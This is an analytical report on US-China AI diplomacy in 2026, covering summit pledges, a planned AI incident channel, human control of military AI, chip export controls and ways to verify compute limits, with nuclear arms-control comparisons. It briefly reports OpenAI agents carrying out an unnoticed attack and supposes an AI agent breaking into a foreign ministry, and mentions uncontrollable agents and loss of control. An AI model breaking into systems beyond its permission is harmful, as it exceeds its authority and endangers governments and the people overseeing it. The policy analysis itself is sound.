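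President Biden and Xi Jinping got further in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The affirmation did not provide for inspections. It also covers only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch because an AI system had reported an attack.

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The two meetings produced new boards for trade and investment and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's vice-premier He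 Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Including AI in the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda, but also ties it to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

After the Washington summit, each government published its own text. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish the incident channel. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and puts the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one calls it AI and puts the exchange "in November". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it.

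InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the US-China communication channel for AI incidents, notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it. Such a loose promise is hard to break. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, the text wouldn't specify how soon Washington had to call or whether it had to hand over the agent's records. The channel also depends on governments knowing what has happened. OpenAI took days to notice its own agents' attack in July, so each government would need to make its companies look for such incidents and report them.

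On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

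Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of this rule, one that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

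These are very different rules. Suppose a commander approves an attack by 500 drones, and software then chooses each drone's target. The second rule allows this because a human launched the operation, but the first seems to require someone to approve all 500 choices. The American government hasn't explained which rule it means, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

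China hasn't publicly confirmed either version. Its account of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Meanwhile, the American military is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

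Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He had told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). These remarks are more open to regulation than his attack on global rules at the same summit, though the two positions are consistent if he is willing to make a deal with China but not with everyone.

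The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government seems to have announced a result by early December.

On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for 2027 to be a year of implementation and for closer coordination on AI safety. 聯合新聞網's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 說明「為何要友好相處」* reports his speech but mentions no talks the week before. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The two governments are already quarrelling over an American warning that companies complying with American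 sanctions could have their assets in China seized.

### Declarations without inspectors

At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a statement recognising the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but didn't sign the ministers' statement. In February 2025, China signed the Paris summit's statement, while the United States and Britain refused. In February 2026, both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, but neither joined the 35 countries that signed a declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

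None of these texts is binding, and the refusals don't show that either power is consistently more willing to agree. In 2024 each backed the other's United Nations resolution on AI. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

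The panel could still be useful, because two governments that disagree about how likely an AI system is to escape control might accept an assessment that neither wrote. But the panel has no power to enter a data centre, and the Global Dialogue can't order anyone to open one.

### A trap or a lead

The Chinese government presents AI as something that should belong to everyone. When a reporter asked about the American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity and warned against drawing ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role. Another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway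 for global governance*.

American talk of safety can look to Beijing like part of an effort to hold China back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

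Bessent would probably accept that description. He told CNBC that America "must stay ahead" because Chinese models are dangerous and America's laboratories are the best defence against them. He saw no conflict between this and the military rule, since a promise to keep humans involved has "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of a promise that takes no advantage away from either side, but a limit on training would fix the gap between the two countries on the day it began. The country behind would give up its chance to catch up, while the country ahead would give up only the chance to extend its lead.

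Some of the Chinese position is convenient for China. Giving the United Nations a central role sounds generous, but it commits China to little as long as the United Nations has no inspectors. Neither government's account of Shenzhen includes an offer to let foreigners into its data centres.

But the two governments describe the dangers in similar terms. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent has said future talks could cover AI agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, also lists loss of control and help with making weapons among the risks. A shared list makes an agreement easier to write, but each side would still have to decide how much of its position to give up.

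### What chip controls do to a future agreement

The United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. The best chip Chinese companies can now buy with a licence is the H200, which Bessent calls Nvidia's second tier. The rules of 16 November also limit their ability to rent more advanced chips in data centres abroad. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few H200s because China wants to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.

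The United States could help bring about an agreement by offering to relax these controls in exchange for inspections. This would give China something it wants now, instead of a promise about how the United States will behave after winning.

American export controls on chips could make a later agreement harder to check. Currently, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the finest ones. Inspectors could start from their sales records, but those records don't include the chips that China makes for itself. Trump acknowledged on 20 November that if America stops selling chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

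Export controls and a treaty could use the same equipment. Congress plans to include several chip measures in this year's defence bill, including a requirement to track licensed chips, according to UA.News' *《南华早报》：中国将与美国国会两党接触*. One way to track a chip is to time its replies. A signal travels at most 300 km in a millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 600 km away and can't be in Shanghai. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look further away. To fool the check, a smuggler would have to extract the secret code that identifies the chip and leave it on another machine in Singapore.

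Such a tool could reassure both sides in a treaty. But in July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. If China first meets this technology as a way of enforcing American export rules, it will have good reason to refuse it later as a neutral inspection tool.

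### How many hidden chips matter

Large data centres are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a site with 50,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts, enough for more than 50,000 American homes. It also needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can see. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory or a hospital, and sixteen use about as much power as ten electric kettles.

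How accurately inspectors have to count depends on the limit they are enforcing. Suppose a country owns a million H100s and inspectors miss 5% of them. At full speed, the 50,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, in less than six hours. Even 1,000 hidden chips would reach it in 12 days. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the 50,000 chips would need almost eight months, which would give spies and informers more time to find them. A low limit is safer if everyone obeys it but much harder to verify. (Real training runs chips below full speed and takes longer, but better algorithms work in the other direction.)

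A state that cheats could spread its hidden chips across 50 ordinary buildings. It would then have to move large amounts of data between them, which slows training and creates network traffic that others might notice.

Inspectors can't count everything that an agreement might need to cover. A better training method can be a few pages of mathematics. A finished model fits on a few disks, so inspectors could check every data centre and still miss a stolen copy leaving the country. Finding a chip also doesn't show whether it is being used to run a model for customers or to train that model's successor.

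The rule that Bessent announced after Shenzhen is among the hardest to check. An inspector might see that a drone's controls require an officer to approve each strike, but a software update could remove that step an hour after the inspector leaves, and satellites could not detect the change. Even with the step in place, an officer who has seconds to decide may approve any strike the machine recommends.

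Abiri's topic is more promising for inspectors. If China and the United States required developers to test models before release, each could ask for the test results and a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code computed from the whole file. Any change to the file changes the code, so inspectors could check whether the company had released the version it tested. These checks wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, which may be the most capable.

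### Six layers and their gaps

The most detailed plan for checking how chips are used is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. They consider rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips and identify six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers.

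Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how chip records could work. While a developer trains a model, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the numbers it is processing, and the developer records the data and method it used. Inspectors later pick some chips at random and re-run small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints match. If the developer used the chips for something else, it will have no genuine training record that reproduces the fingerprints.

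Sampling makes inspection more practical because inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 chips and 100 of them are doing forbidden work. If inspectors check 500 at random, they have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only ten chips are doing forbidden work, the chance falls to about 40%. Sampling also can't detect chips that the country never declared.

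The developer would also worry that inspectors might steal its methods. One answer is to re-run the work on a computer that stays in the developer's building and reports only whether the fingerprints match. Both governments would have to trust that computer, but either could hide a back door in it. To reduce that risk, they might buy the parts at random from ordinary shops and let each side take some apart for inspection.

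Using six methods makes up for weaknesses in each, as long as the weaknesses differ. If each method had only a 40% chance of catching a particular violation, six independent methods would together catch it 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). In the earlier example of a state that valued winning the race at 100 points, inspectors needed a more than 91% chance of catching a violation to deter cheating, so six weak methods would be enough. But if one flaw could defeat all three methods that use hardware, there would be only four independent chances, and the total would fall to 87%, which is too low to stop the state from cheating.

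Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies in their plan don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker. They think confident verification would require significant progress on a long list of research problems. They also warn that monitoring needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Their plan doesn't try to cover small projects.

The methods would also become available at different times. Chip designers could add security features to future chips, but existing chips would stay in use. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and every new chip had the features from the start, half of all chips would still lack them after one year and an eighth after three. Devices attached to existing chips could be ready sooner, though engineers would have to install them in data centres that companies can't easily switch off.

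Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, so they could start before methods that do. But they might not work equally well in China and the United States. A Chinese or American engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project in their own country could be charged with espionage, so each government would have to promise in advance not to punish people for exposing its cheating.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

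People who hope for an AI treaty often point to nuclear arms control, because the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements even while preparing for nuclear war with each other. The comparison works better on some points than others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Scarce ingredient** | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| **Traces it leaves** | Radiation | Heat and power use, like other computing |
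| **Ordinary uses** | A few, mainly reactors | Nearly every industry |
| **Testing** | Explosions that distant instruments detect | Looks like other computing |
| **Copying** | Every warhead needs its own material | Anyone with the file can copy a model |
| **Owners** | Governments | Mostly companies |

The strongest similarity between AI and nuclear weapons is that both depend on a scarce ingredient. Chip production is concentrated in so few companies that it may be easier to monitor than uranium mining, at least until China's own factories catch up. Inspections can also reveal secrets, a problem that arms controllers have partly solved. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk could X-ray departing rail cars to tell permitted missiles from banned ones without examining the whole design.

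The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker for small violations, as Aschenbrenner argued. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, so fifty hidden warheads would have added only about 3% to either side's force. But if an AI agreement set a low limit on the size of training runs, a country could complete a banned run using only a hidden 5% of its AI chips.

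The superpowers often left rules out of their treaties when they couldn't verify them. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections: the Soviet Union had offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Underground testing went on for decades. A similar AI agreement would cover the largest data centres first and leave out research and small training runs, which would be a serious gap if small runs could eventually produce dangerous systems.

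The incident channel also has nuclear precedents. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement specified which events required notification, which the AI texts of September 2026 do not. The two governments could copy it without inspecting chips. For example, they could promise to report within a day any agent that enters the other side's government or military systems without permission.

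China's nuclear policy is less encouraging. In Shenzhen the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times argues that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic yet, because China's arsenal is far smaller than the other two. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their missiles in 1972, when they were roughly equal. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. If China applies the Global Times argument to AI, it may agree to hotlines and shared principles now but refuse limits until it has caught up. Many people who want limits think that would be too late.
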